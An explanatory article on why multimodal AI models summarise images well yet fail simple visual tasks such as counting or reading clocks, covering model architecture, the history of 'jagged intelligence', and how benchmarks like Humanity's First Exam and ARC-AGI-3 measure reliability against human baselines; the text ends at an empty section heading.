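# Uneven abilities in multimodal AI models: good summaries, failures on simple visual tasks

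## What does it mean for a multimodal model to have uneven abilities?

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images, and often video, as input alongside text. Researchers also call it a vision-language model (VLM) or a multimodal large language model (MLLM). ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all run on such models, so a user can upload a picture, ask a question about it and get a written answer. A model has uneven, or jagged, abilities when its strengths and weaknesses don't match what people find easy or hard. For example, it may explain a complicated diagram correctly and then miscount the boxes in it.

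Suppose the picture is a photograph of a dining table after a child's birthday party. It shows half a cake, torn wrapping paper, dirty plates, forks lying at odd angles (some partly under napkins) and a clock on the wall. A user asks the model to summarise the picture, say what is going on, and count the forks.

Summarisation means giving the main content in shorter form. A summary of this photograph can leave out the clock and most of the cutlery, many different wordings would do, and a small mistake about one plate rarely spoils the result. Inference means concluding something that the image does not show outright, for instance that the guests were children and have gone home. It rests partly on visible cues and partly on general knowledge about birthday parties, which can make up for a cue that the model missed. Counting the forks is a specific visual task, which means that the answer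 depends on one exact fact in the image, such as a count, a position or a letter. If there are eleven forks, an answer of ten is wrong, even if the model describes the cake well.

Reading the wall clock is even harder. It is a procedural task, one that requires several exact visual steps in order: finding the hands, telling the hour hand from the minute hand, judging both angles, and combining them. Counting how often a child claps in a video is also a procedural task. Errors accumulate in such tasks. If four independent steps each succeeded 95% of the time, all four would succeed together only about 81% of the time.

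These categories overlap. A model may need to read the clock to infer whether the party has ended, and then the inference is only as reliable as the reading. The common claim that models are strong at inference should therefore specify which inferences. The weakness is also partial, since leading models of late 2026 answer most elementary visual questions correctly on a single try. Much of the interest is now in how reliably they do so and where the remaining errors cluster.

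### How a model processes an image

*Where to Connect?* (2026) describes a typical multimodal model as having three parts: a vision encoder, a connector (also called an adapter or projector) and a large language model. The model processes an image in four steps.

The software first cuts the image into non-overlapping square patches. In the notation of *Beyond Token Stacking* (2026), the number of patches is N = HW/P², where H and W are the image's height and width in pixels and P is the side length of a patch. According to *Delta-LLaVA* (2025), most current models use an encoder with a patch size of 14 pixels, so an image 336 pixels square gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches. A fork in the foreground may cover several patches, while one at the far end of the table may fill only part of a patch.

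The vision encoder then turns each patch into a list of numbers. It is usually a transformer, the same type of network as the language model. Its layers mix information between patches, so the numbers for one patch also reflect what surrounds it. Many models use the encoder from CLIP, which was trained on large collections of images paired with text. The encoder's layers hold visual information at different levels of detail, but *Where to Connect?* notes that most designs pass the output of only one fixed layer to the language model.

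Next, the connector converts the encoder's output into visual tokens, the image-derived units that the language model processes alongside words. *Vision Inference Former* (2026) describes this as a map from vectors of the length the encoder uses to vectors of the length the language model uses. The simplest connectors are one or two layers of arithmetic and produce one visual token for every patch. Others compress the image into fewer tokens. *LLaVA-UHD v4* (2026) lists two influential early designs: Flamingo's connector, which reduces its visual input to 64 tokens, and BLIP-2's, which uses 32. The same image of the birthday table would take up 576 tokens with a simple connector and 32 in BLIP-2.

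Researchers disagree about how much the compression matters. *MS-Resampler* (2026) notes that when developers train only the connector and leave the encoder and language model unchanged, the connector determines what visual information reaches the language model. But *LLaVA-UHD v4* reports contradictory findings. One group attributed large gains to connectors that preserve the spatial layout of the patches, while another found that the connector's design hardly mattered compared with image resolution and the number of tokens.

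In the last step, the language model receives the visual tokens and the user's question as one sequence and predicts the answer one token at a time. (Flamingo and similar models instead feed the visual information into the language model through extra layers.) The model produces a count such as "eleven" by the same next-token prediction as a description such as "birthday party", with no dedicated component for counting or measuring.

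Training usually follows the same division of parts. *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes a two-stage recipe that starts with a language model already trained on text. Developers first train only the connector, then train the connector and the language model together on visual instructions. Developers of some recent models instead train them on images and text together from the start. Companies seldom publish the full design of their strongest models, so the four steps fit open research models best.

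### Where the word "jagged" comes from

The term "jagged technological frontier" comes from a study of office work. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), a Harvard Business School working paper, proposed that AI does some tasks easily, while others that seem about as difficult are beyond it. In the paper's experiment with management consultants, the frontier separated tasks where AI helped the consultants from tasks where it made their work worse. The term described people working with AI and had no particular connection with images.

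In July 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy applied the word to the models themselves in *Jagged Intelligence*, a short post on X. His examples were mostly textual. Leading models could solve complex mathematics problems but could also make mistakes when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger, or how many times the letter "r" occurs in "barrier". He also gave one visual example, in which models could identify thousands of kinds of dogs and flowers but could not tell whether two circles overlap. That example still describes the problem well, even though the models have changed.

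Karpathy introduced the phrase as his own. Three minutes later Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the working paper, replied with a link to it, and Karpathy answered that maybe he had come across it before. O'Toole (2026) reproduces the exchange in *Phrase*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, and concludes that the paper probably inspired the phrase. That seems likely, though Karpathy's reply doesn't confirm it.

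By 2026 the phrase was standard. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, used it for models that win gold at the mathematics olympiad but cannot reliably read a clock. That June, The Yale Review published *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay by Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognition at the Santa Fe Institute. Her definition is usefully narrower than Karpathy's because it stresses failure on problems *similar* to those a model solves. In one of her examples, researchers at Apple took a school arithmetic problem about picking kiwis and added the irrelevant remark that five of the fruit were a bit small. Changes of that sort made the models they tested do substantially worse. Mitchell argues that skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things in people, but not in AI.

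Mitchell and Karpathy disagree about how fundamental these failures are. Karpathy wrote in 2024 that he did not think they were fundamental. He mainly blamed a lack of "cognitive self-knowledge", roughly a model's grasp of what it does and does not know, and expected better training methods to help. Mitchell holds that the inconsistency arguably results from intrinsic limits of networks that learn by imitating language, and she observes that the odd failures have persisted as the systems improved. Karpathy's later *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026) is somewhat closer to her view, though it does not rule out the gaps closing. He argues that people should not be surprised to get a very different kind of intelligence, since the architecture, the data, the training algorithms and above all the optimisation pressure differ from anything in biology.

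### Moravec's paradox

Long before language models, people observed that tasks easy for humans can be hard for machines. The best-known statement of this is in roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to bring computers to adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Arvind Narayanan quotes the passage in his January 2026 essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*.

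*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes this unevenness in earlier computers and robots. By 1965 computers were proving theorems and solving calculus problems about as well and as fast as first-year college students. In the early 1970s researchers attached television cameras and robot arms to such machines, and the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table. When Moravec wrote, a desk-sized computer could play chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but the only robots that could find and move ordinary chess pieces were complex and unreliable.

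His explanation was evolutionary. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have become very efficient at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and people are, in absolute terms, not very good at it. They overlook their skill at seeing because everyone has it. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) compares multiplying ten-digit numbers in one's head with drawing a box around each cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s, but software did not match people at finding the cats until the 2010s.

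Narayanan disputes nearly all of this. He writes that nobody has ever tested the paradox by plotting a sample of tasks by their difficulty for people and for AI. He thinks the pattern comes from how tasks are selected. Thousands of tasks are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is, and nobody discusses them. Many others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices, and few serious researchers work on them. When both groups are left out, the remaining tasks will show a negative correlation whether or not the full set does. He also points out that computer vision was a favourite example of the paradox until object recognition improved sharply around 2012, when people stopped citing it.

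The selection argument is a good one, and it also applies to collections of amusing AI failures, since people rarely post the questions that a model got right. But it does not explain the failures away. For example, Narayanan lists tic-tac-toe as easy for both people and AI, while Karpathy lists it among the things that language models of 2024 got wrong. Both can be right, because a programmer can write a perfect tic-tac-toe player in an afternoon without using a language model. Whether a task is easy for AI therefore depends on the system.

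The paradox also fits multimodal models poorly because it contrasts perception with reasoning, while the strong and weak cases here both fall within vision. Karpathy's models could name a flower but not check whether two circles overlap, and both tasks are perception.

### Jagged compared with what?

An AI model's abilities look jagged because we compare them with how hard tasks are for humans. Karpathy made this point in passing, using "by human standards" twice in one sentence. In the journal version of the consultants study, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) state explicitly that jaggedness is relative to "expectations based on human capabilities". In their diagram, the frontier looks ragged against a line joining tasks that workers perceive as about equally hard.

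The same results can look even when the tasks are divided differently. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, trained a small language model from scratch on a million solutions to the 15-puzzle, the game of sliding numbered tiles into order. The model solved 99.9% of randomly scrambled boards, none of which had appeared in its training. But it failed on a board one move from the solution and on a board that was already solved, where it only had to stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

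This is absurd by human standards, but the training data account for it. Only about one in three million randomly scrambled boards lies within 20 moves of the solution, so easy boards were scarce in training. People judge difficulty by the number of moves a board needs, but the model does well where similar examples were plentiful and badly where they were scarce, roughly as one would expect of any learner. Bhatia's model is tiny and handles no images, so it doesn't explain why a multimodal model miscounts forks, but it does show that a strange-looking profile of abilities can have an ordinary cause.

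Human abilities are uneven as well. In 1873 William Shanks published 707 digits of pi after several years of hand calculation, but a slip made every digit after the 527th wrong. Moravec used the story to show how weak people are at arithmetic. In *Ripples and Puddles* (2000), he argued that perception programs look poor because they compete where humans and animals are most expert, while reasoning programs look good because humans reason awkwardly. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) argues that every intelligent system has blind spots, and that it is anthropocentric to treat the human pattern as the standard for general intelligence. It concludes that a blunder on an obvious task does not by itself show that a system lacks general intelligence, and that an excellent IQ test score does not show that it has broad abilities.

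This seems right as a point about intelligence in general, but it is less useful to someone who needs to know how many forks there are. People judge what to trust by what they know of other people, and a person who can describe the party in detail can nearly always count the forks. A user who reads an accurate summary will therefore tend to believe the count that follows it. For that reason, it is worth continuing to compare models with humans, even if human abilities are not a natural standard for intelligence.

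A comparison with human performance needs to specify which people, because abilities vary. Almost any adult can see whether two circles overlap, but few can name more than a few dozen flowers. A model that names flowers far better than the general public may therefore only match a botanist. Stanford HAI's charts give the best model's score as a percentage of a human baseline, so 105% means 5% better than the human score, and how impressive that is depends on who took the test.

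## How is the gap between models and people measured?

Researchers usually give a model and some people the same questions and compare how many each gets right. The result depends on who the people are, how the researchers picked the questions, how many tries the model had and what software ran it. Some of these choices can change a score by more than the difference between two leading models.

### One try or several

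The simplest score is pass@1, the share of questions a model answers correctly on a single try. Pass@k is the share it answers correctly at least once in k tries, and pass^k is the share it answers correctly in all k tries. As k increases, pass@k can rise but not fall, and the reverse is true of pass^k.

Suppose a model has a 97% chance of answering each question correctly, and its errors are independent, meaning that one wrong answer does not change the chance of another. The probability of four correct answers in a row is 0.97⁴, or about 0.885, and the probability of sixteen in a row is 0.97¹⁶, or about 0.614. The probability of at least one correct answer in four is 1 − 0.03⁴, which is above 0.999999. The model's developer could therefore truthfully report a score of 97%, 89%, 61% or, after rounding, 100%, depending on which of these probabilities the score represents.

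Real errors are rarely independent. A second model might also score 97% on a single try, but always miss the same three questions in every hundred. Its pass@k and pass^k are both 97% for any k, because repeating a question never changes whether it answers correctly. Most models fall somewhere between this one and a model whose errors are independent. When pass@k is far above pass^k, the model can do many tasks that it does not do consistently. When both are low, it mostly lacks the ability, at least under the test conditions.

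Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests how well models interpret scientific images and runs each of its 161 tasks three times. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra look about equally good on pass@3, because each solved about three-quarters of the tasks at least once. But GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the tasks all three times, and Kimi K3.1 Pro only 45%.

A high pass@k also helps a user only if they can recognise the correct answer among the k answers. With a computer program, the user can run each version to see whether it works. But if three tries at counting the forks on the birthday table give ten, eleven and twelve, the user has to count the forks to know which answer is right, and then no longer needs the model. For specific visual tasks, pass@1 and pass^k are therefore closer to what a user gets.

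### Humanity's First Exam

On November 24, 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark, or standard test, built around this distinction. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 short prompts that most people should find easy. The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test of expert knowledge.

They began with AI mistakes that people had shared widely on X and Reddit, expanded these into a pilot set of 500 prompts, and sorted the pilot set into 23 narrow skills. Then they wrote new questions, or seeds, each meant to test a single skill. Every seed had to meet three criteria:

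- **Simplicity:** it is easy to explain both the task and the mistake.
- **Relatability:** people can solve it with common sense or perception, without expert knowledge.
- **Shock value:** a leading model's failure looks absurd next to its other abilities.

Kelly and colleagues also ran each candidate seed four times on each of five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and kept it only if at least one model made at least one error. In total, 321 seeds met all the conditions, and the final exam has 136 families of four prompts across 20 skills. In one public example, the model has to count the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

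*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test made up of families of prompts. Each family has a seed and three variations, which change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. The models had no system prompt, web search or code. The main score is family pass^4, which gives a model credit for a family only if all sixteen answers are correct, four for each of the four prompts. This is much stricter than ordinary pass^4, which needs four correct answers to one prompt. The team sampled every prompt six times, presumably so the estimate would depend less on which four answers they counted.

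Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family score, at 92.4%. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

A family requires sixteen correct answers, so the 85.8% should be compared with 0.614, not with the 0.885 in the example above. The leading models did much better than they would have if their errors were independent, which means that their errors cluster in certain families. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of single tries right. Independent errors at that rate would give a family score of about 70%, well below its actual 92.4%. Its errors fell almost entirely in about ten of the 136 families, where it got roughly three answers in ten wrong. For a user, this is better than the same number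 of errors spread across all families, provided the user knows which tasks to avoid.

Kelly and colleagues also report a "Family Reliability Gap", which is family pass@4 minus family pass^4. It ranges from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points, and they interpret it as the difference between what a model can do and what it does reliably. However, the gap adds little to the family pass^4 score, because family pass@4 is so close to 100% for every model that the gap is roughly 100 minus family pass^4. The model that scored 18.6% on family pass^4 still reached at least 98.5% on family pass@4. Faisal describes family pass@4 as solving a family at least once. If one correct answer anywhere in the family is enough, a model that was right half the time, with independent errors, would miss only about one family in 65,000.

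*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 73% of the wrong answers on the exam were errors of visual perception. Misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23%. Part of the 73% reflects the exam's composition, since 316 of the 544 prompts (58%) include an image. Even allowing for that, models were about twice as likely to answer incorrectly when a prompt included an image as when it contained only text.

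Kelly and colleagues also varied how much the models reasoned before answering. Extra reasoning produced "far smaller gains" on visual perception than on text and symbolic tasks. This fits the idea that longer reasoning helps less when the model has misread the image, but does not establish it.

The exam is also fairly small. Each family counts for about 0.7 percentage points, and a score near 86% has a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so small differences between models with similar scores mean little. Google DeepMind keeps 432 of the prompts private so that developers cannot train on them, but this means outsiders can inspect only the other 112.

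### Selecting questions that models fail

Any test that keeps only the questions models get wrong makes the models look worse than they are in everyday use. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a researcher collects 10,000 everyday questions about photographs. A model errs 1% of the time on 9,800 ordinary questions and 90% of the time on 200 hard ones, such as those about overlapping cutlery. The researcher runs every question once, keeps the ones the model got wrong, and later runs those again.

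| Type of question | Number | Error rate per try | Wrong on the first run (kept) | Wrong again on the second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,800 | 1% | 98 | 1 |
| Hard | 200 | 90% | 180 | 162 |
| All | 10,000 | 2.8% | 278 | 163 |

The model is wrong on 2.8% of everyday questions but on 59% of the kept ones, so the kept set would be a very poor guide to its everyday error rate. It would also give a false impression of progress. The model scored 0% on these 278 questions in the first run, because only questions it got wrong were kept, and 41% in the second, although the model had not changed. The score rose because the model had missed most of the set's ordinary questions by chance in the first run and got them right in the second.

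For Humanity's Last Exam, organisers tested every question on leading AI models and rejected any that a model answered correctly (University of Sydney, 2026). This filtering is a large part of why the first scores were so low, even though chatbots were scoring above 90% on popular tests.

The filter for Humanity's First Exam was much looser, because one error in twenty tries was enough to admit a seed. A question that all five models got wrong only 1% of the time would still have an 18% chance of being admitted. The exam therefore probably mixes real weak points with questions that models almost always get right, which helps explain how models can score 97% on a set selected for failure. Still, neither GPT-6.2 Astra's 97.8% nor its 92.4% is an estimate of how often it errs in ordinary use. The shock value criterion skews the selection further, since it favours failures that make good social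 media posts. Narayanan raised the same selection problem about Moravec's paradox, but in this benchmark the selection is deliberate.

The reply is that such a set can still find weak points, because people can solve the questions. If nobody could count the steaming mugs, a model's failure might only show that the picture was ambiguous. Faisal reports that at least three of four independent raters answered every seed correctly, which makes that explanation unlikely for most of the exam. In the invented example, hard questions were 2% of the original collection but 65% of the kept set, so the researcher would have learned correctly that overlapping cutlery is a problem. This seems a good defence of using these benchmarks to find where models fail, though they are much less suited to measuring how often models fail.

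### The people in the comparison

Some people may fail a task that people in general can solve. According to Faisal, the raters for Humanity's First Exam averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. If that average covers the final seeds, then about 37% of them were each missed by one of the four raters. The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single attempt, which is higher than the raters' average.

This does not show that the models see better than people, because the raters answered only the seeds, while the models also answered the variations, and people in such studies misread questions or lose interest. It does show that the human score is below 100%, and that the raters' single-attempt average is not comparable with family pass^4. People who erred independently at the raters' rate would get sixteen answers in a row right only about 21% of the time. Their true score would probably be higher,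 since human errors cluster too. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested this with everyday reasoning questions in text. Participants answered the same questions twice, and their accuracy on the two occasions was only moderately correlated (0.60). Those who got a question wrong the first time were much more likely to get it wrong again. A fair comparison of reliability would give people the same repeated questions as the models, ideally with enough time between rounds for them to forget their answers.

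The human baseline also depends on how many people are tested, partly because there are several ways to combine their answers. If five people each have an 80% chance of being right, independently of one another, the majority will be right 94% of the time. A benchmark could report either 80%, the accuracy of a typical person, or 94%, the accuracy of the group's majority vote.

A third option is to report human agreement, or how often people give the same answer as one another, but this is especially hard to compare with pass@k. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), for example, describes a test of everyday visual inference that gave each model three attempts per question. Suppose a model on some test is right 60% of the time on each try, with independent errors. It would get at least one of three tries right 94% of the time, so its pass@3 would be 94%. If people also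 agreed with one another on 94% of answers, a chart could show the two as equal, even though the model would be wrong 40% of the time when asked once. Pass@1 is the closest equivalent of a person's single answer. A comparison with the committee of five would use the majority of five model answers.

Time and viewing conditions also affect the human score. Someone who sees the birthday table for two seconds on a phone may well miss a fork under a napkin, while someone with a large screen and no time limit can zoom in and check. Models can often do the same. In VIALS-AA, they could run code and enlarge images, and GPT-6 Astra answered one question about a gel (a laboratory image of separated proteins) by enlarging a picture only 412 pixels wide fourfold. A human baseline for that task should let people zoom too, so that the measured gap doesn't partly reflect a difference in tools.

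### Resized images, lucky guesses and AI judges

A model can also fail because a detail never reached it. If software shrinks a photograph from 4,032 pixels wide to 336 before the vision encoder processes it, a minute hand 12 pixels thick becomes one pixel thick, and a thinner one may disappear. A person who looks at the original photograph is taking an easier test. *GardenBench* (2026), a daily test of ordinary tasks, sends the same bytes to every provider, but the models may still work from different pictures because each provider may resize the file after receiving it. The most direct check is to show people the reduced image and see whether they can still answer.

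Conversely, a model may get a question right without using the image. For example, it can answer from general knowledge when asked how many legs the dog in a photograph has. Researchers test for this with a blind control, in which they ask the same question without the image and tell the model to give its best guess. If a model scores 70% with the images and 45% without them, the images account for only 25 points of its score. The blind score can be well above chance (25% on questions with four options) because the wording or the options give the answer away.

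Some questions are much easier to guess than others. The correct answer for the coffee mugs is four, so a model that always guessed a small number would sometimes be right. The answer for the neon sign is a sequence of five colours. With eight colours to choose from, a random guess would be right about once in 33,000 tries. The blind control shows that a model could have guessed an answer, but not that it did so when it had the image. A model may answer that a dog has four legs without a picture and still count the legs when it has one. Researchers can distinguish guessing from counting by using pictures in which the usual answer is wrong, such as a dog with three legs.

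Marking can also introduce errors. A count is easy to check automatically, but a model may write "about 40 to 50 kilodaltons" where the reference answer is "40-50 kDa", so many benchmarks use another language model to judge whether the two match. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists an "Equality Checker LLM" among its methods. The effect of the judge's mistakes depends on the score. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of correct answers at random, a perfect model's pass@1 falls only to 98%, but its chance of getting sixteen answers in a row accepted falls to 72%. Wrongly accepting answers inflates pass@k instead. If the judge accepts 5% of wrong answers, a model that is never right will appear to solve about 19% of questions at least once in four tries. The strict scores that expose unreliable models are therefore also the most sensitive to a judge that rejects correct answers.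 *GardenBench* limits the problem by using only tasks with a clear pass or fail.

### The software around the model

The software that runs a model during a test is called a harness. It sends the questions, controls what the model can remember and passes on the model's answers or actions. The harness can have a very large effect on scores, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, in which players have to work out the rules and the goal.

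OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, gives the model's score as 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the organisation that runs the benchmark, confirms that score but also reports 62.7%. Both are correct. They come from different harnesses, and also from different settings for how much the model reasons. ARC Prize's results for three of those settings separate the two effects:

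| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

At the same level of effort, changing the harness shifts the score by 36 to 80 points. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long conversations so that they fit in its memory.

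OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, the score rose to 38.3%.

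OpenAI's argument is sound, although the company benefits from the higher scores. Its products keep the model's reasoning, so a test that discards it measures something few users encounter. People also remember what they were thinking a move ago. ARC Prize argues that the standard harness makes models easier to compare because it gives every provider's model the same minimal interface. The choice of setup can change which model leads. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter but 70.3% with the standard harness, where Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result with labels, which seems the best solution.

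A reader who takes 100% to be normal human performance could also underestimate how well models compare with people. The percentages measure how efficiently a model plays compared with a human baseline, which ARC Prize took from about 500 members of the public. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among the players who completed it, so it excludes those who gave up. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on this scale. By that estimate, GPT-6 Astra did better than the average tester even with the less favourable harness, scoring 62.7%.

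These scores also don't measure vision in the ordinary sense. People play the games as moving pictures, but OpenAI notes that the model receives each frame as text, with the contents of the grid written out. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score is strong evidence that it can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game, but not that it could find the same shapes in a photograph.

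## Where do models match or exceed people, and where does that strength end?

Leading multimodal models beat the general public at reading most kinds of chart and answer many expert questions that few people could. There is less evidence that they summarise pictures as well as people do. They are much weaker at everyday visual inference. In a 2026 test of what people can work out from ordinary scenes, the best model scored 54% and people scored 93%.

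### Summaries and captions

Researchers usually compare descriptions of a picture by showing people two of them, without saying who or what wrote each, and asking which is better. They often turn the votes into scores using Elo, the chess rating system, in which beating a higher-rated opponent earns more points.

*RubiCap* (2026), a paper on training models to write detailed captions, reports a comparison in which expert annotators judged captions written by models and by human experts. The models' captions were more specific. For example, they named the model of a machine gun and the brand behind a logo. But the human captions were more precise about the number of objects. Layout also affected the votes. One larger model wrote long captions with nested bullet points, which the annotators found hard to read, so it could lose a vote even when its caption was accurate.

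*MONET* (2026), which presents a large dataset of captioned images, reports a similar study of 5,000 images. Raters preferred the longer captions from the models Gemini and InternVL3-8B to the images' original captions, although they had been warned that long captions may sound detailed but include invented content. This is only indirect evidence of how models compare with people, because the original captions may not have been meant as full descriptions.

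The results also depend on who votes. *CapArena* (2025) compared detailed captions, with human-written ones as the baseline. Its raters were all graduate students in natural language processing who knew the captioning task, so they probably notice invented details more often than most readers would.

All three studies concern captions for single images. None compares models with people at summarising a long document or a video, so they cannot support the claim that models match people at those tasks.

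An older comparison did use video, but it tested question answering instead of summaries. *AutoEval-Video* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) contains 327 open-ended questions about short YouTube clips. Three people averaged 72.8%, and the best model, GPT-4V, scored 32.2%. The people watched the full videos, while GPT-4V received 16 frames joined into one image. It scored only 22.2% with eight frames, so missing frames probably explain part of the gap. GPT-4V is several generations old, so its score is weak evidence about current models. Its answers were often too general, though, and that fault is still relevant. "The liquid changes colour" would be acceptable in a summary of a chemistry experiment but useless to someone who asked what colour the liquid turned.

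### Why a summary is forgiving

A summary is easier to get right than a list of answers because the writer chooses which details to mention. Someone describing the birthday table can write "dirty plates and cutlery" without saying how many forks there are.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a picture contains 30 details and a model has an 80% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. It will correctly answer a question about a randomly chosen detail 80% of the time. If a task requires all 30 details, the model will succeed with probability 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1%. Now suppose it writes a summary that mentions only five prominent details, such as a cake, and it gets each of these right 97% of the time. The summary will be fully correct with probability 0.97⁵, or about 86%.

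These figures can all describe the same model. If it gets each of five details right 97% of the time and averages 80% over all 30, it must average about 77% on the other 25. If its errors were independent, its chance of getting all 30 right would be about 0.1%. Real errors cluster, so the true chance would be higher, but the summary would remain by far the easier task.

Many details also point to the same gist, so a model can miss some and still get the gist right. Suppose five cues suggest a birthday party, the model recognises each independently with probability 0.8, and any three are enough. It will identify the party 94% of the time, although it will recognise all five cues only 33% of the time. This redundancy doesn't help the model count forks, because recognising the cake does not correct for a missed fork.

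Finally, raters seldom check every detail. If a rater checks two of the five details in the summary above, they will find no error in 94% of summaries, even though only 86% are fully correct. This problem is worse for longer descriptions, because at the same 97% accuracy per detail, a caption with 20 details would be fully correct only 54% of the time. The raters in *MONET* may have preferred long captions because the extra detail was accurate and useful, or because they missed some of the errors, and Elo scores can't show which.

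People and models can both leave out of a caption whatever they are unsure of, so their captions may look equally good even if one could have answered far more questions about the picture. Equally good captions are therefore weak evidence that a model takes in as much of a picture as a person does.

### Expert questions

The benchmarks MMMU and Humanity's Last Exam both test specialised academic knowledge. No one is an expert in all the subjects of either test, so a model could outscore almost anyone without matching the specialists in each field. MMMU's questions come with images, but many of those in Humanity's Last Exam do not, so a high score on Humanity's Last Exam is mainly evidence of knowledge and reasoning, and only partly of vision.

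In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) say that current models excel at many complex tasks that need advanced perception and knowledge. But they argue that a good enough written description could usually replace the image in an expert question without changing the problem. For example, once a student has listed the components of a circuit diagram, their values and how they connect, the remaining work is physics. A model that reads those few facts correctly can rely on what it learned from text for the rest.

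This seems right for many questions, though not all. A radiologist may struggle to put into words everything that makes a scan look abnormal. Still, the argument explains how a model can do well on expert questions and badly on the fork question. An expert question may require five visual facts and years of study, while the fork question requires no study but depends on finding every fork.

### Charts

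Chart-reading tests allow a more direct comparison between models and the general public. The Visualization Literacy Assessment Test (VLAT) has 53 questions about 12 charts, with tasks such as reading a value, finding the highest point or comparing two items. According to *Do LLMs Have Visualization Literacy?* (2025), GPT-4 outperformed people on only 14 questions, and an early Gemini model did so on 15. GPT-4 did better than random guessing on fewer than half of the questions.

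About a year and a half later, Seto, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models in *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (2026). They drew new charts and wrote new questions so that the models could not rely on memorised answers, and asked each question 120 times with the options in different orders. Gemini 3 Flash answered 94% correctly and GPT-5.2 Pro 91%. Each outperformed the public on 47 of the 53 questions, where outperforming meant a perfect score or a lead of more than five percentage points. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80%, but this probably understates its ability. It tended to explain its answers when the marking script was designed for a single letter, so the script sometimes marked correct answers wrong.

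The overall scores hide large differences between questions:

| Question | General public | GPT-5.2 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an absolute value from a stacked bar chart | 38% | 95% | 100% |
| Compare two regions on a shaded map | 92% | 1% | 100% |
| Read a value from a scatterplot | 85% | 33% | 7% |
| Find the highest or lowest value on a stacked area chart | 97% | 0% | 35% |

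People find stacked bars hard to read because most segments do not start at the bottom of the chart, so they have to estimate where both ends lie. The models had little trouble with stacked bars. But on the stacked area chart, GPT-5.2 Pro never chose the right answer in 120 tries, when random guessing would have been right about 30 times. It must have been repeating the same mistake, unless the question was flawed.

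Seto and colleagues took the human scores from the original test and did not give their new version to people. So if all three models fail a new question, the cause could be a shared weakness, a harder chart or an error in the answer key. The broad result is more reliable, since it would take many faulty questions to reverse a lead on 47 out of 53.

Models also find it easier to read a chart than to judge whether it is misleading. In a separate experiment, none of the same three models could reliably list the misleading elements, such as a distorted scale, in 2,855 charts. On 285 charts from which the researchers had removed the misleading elements, Claude Opus 4.5 reported 250 problems that were not there, GPT-5.2 Pro reported 418 and Gemini 3 Flash reported 625, or about one to two per chart. The most common false report was that something was too small, which is partly a matter of opinion.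 The experiment had no human baseline, so it does not show whether people are better at this.

Scientific visualisations, such as pictures of air flowing around a wing or of the inside of a body reconstructed from scans, are less familiar than bar charts. Do, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SVLAT*, developed a literacy test for them with 49 items based on 18 visualisations and illustrations. Do, Ta and Wang (2026), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Scientific Visualization Literacy*, gave the test to six models and compared them with 485 people. Gemini scored highest and exceeded the human average on every subset they evaluated. The three open-source models stayed below the human average.

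The models did best on scientific illustrations, searching for something in the picture, and spatial understanding. They did worse at estimating quantities and at interpreting pictures of flow, where they often got the direction wrong. Gemini beat the average of 485 members of the public, but that does not show it is as good as a scientist who uses these pictures every week.

### Logic puzzles with simple pictures

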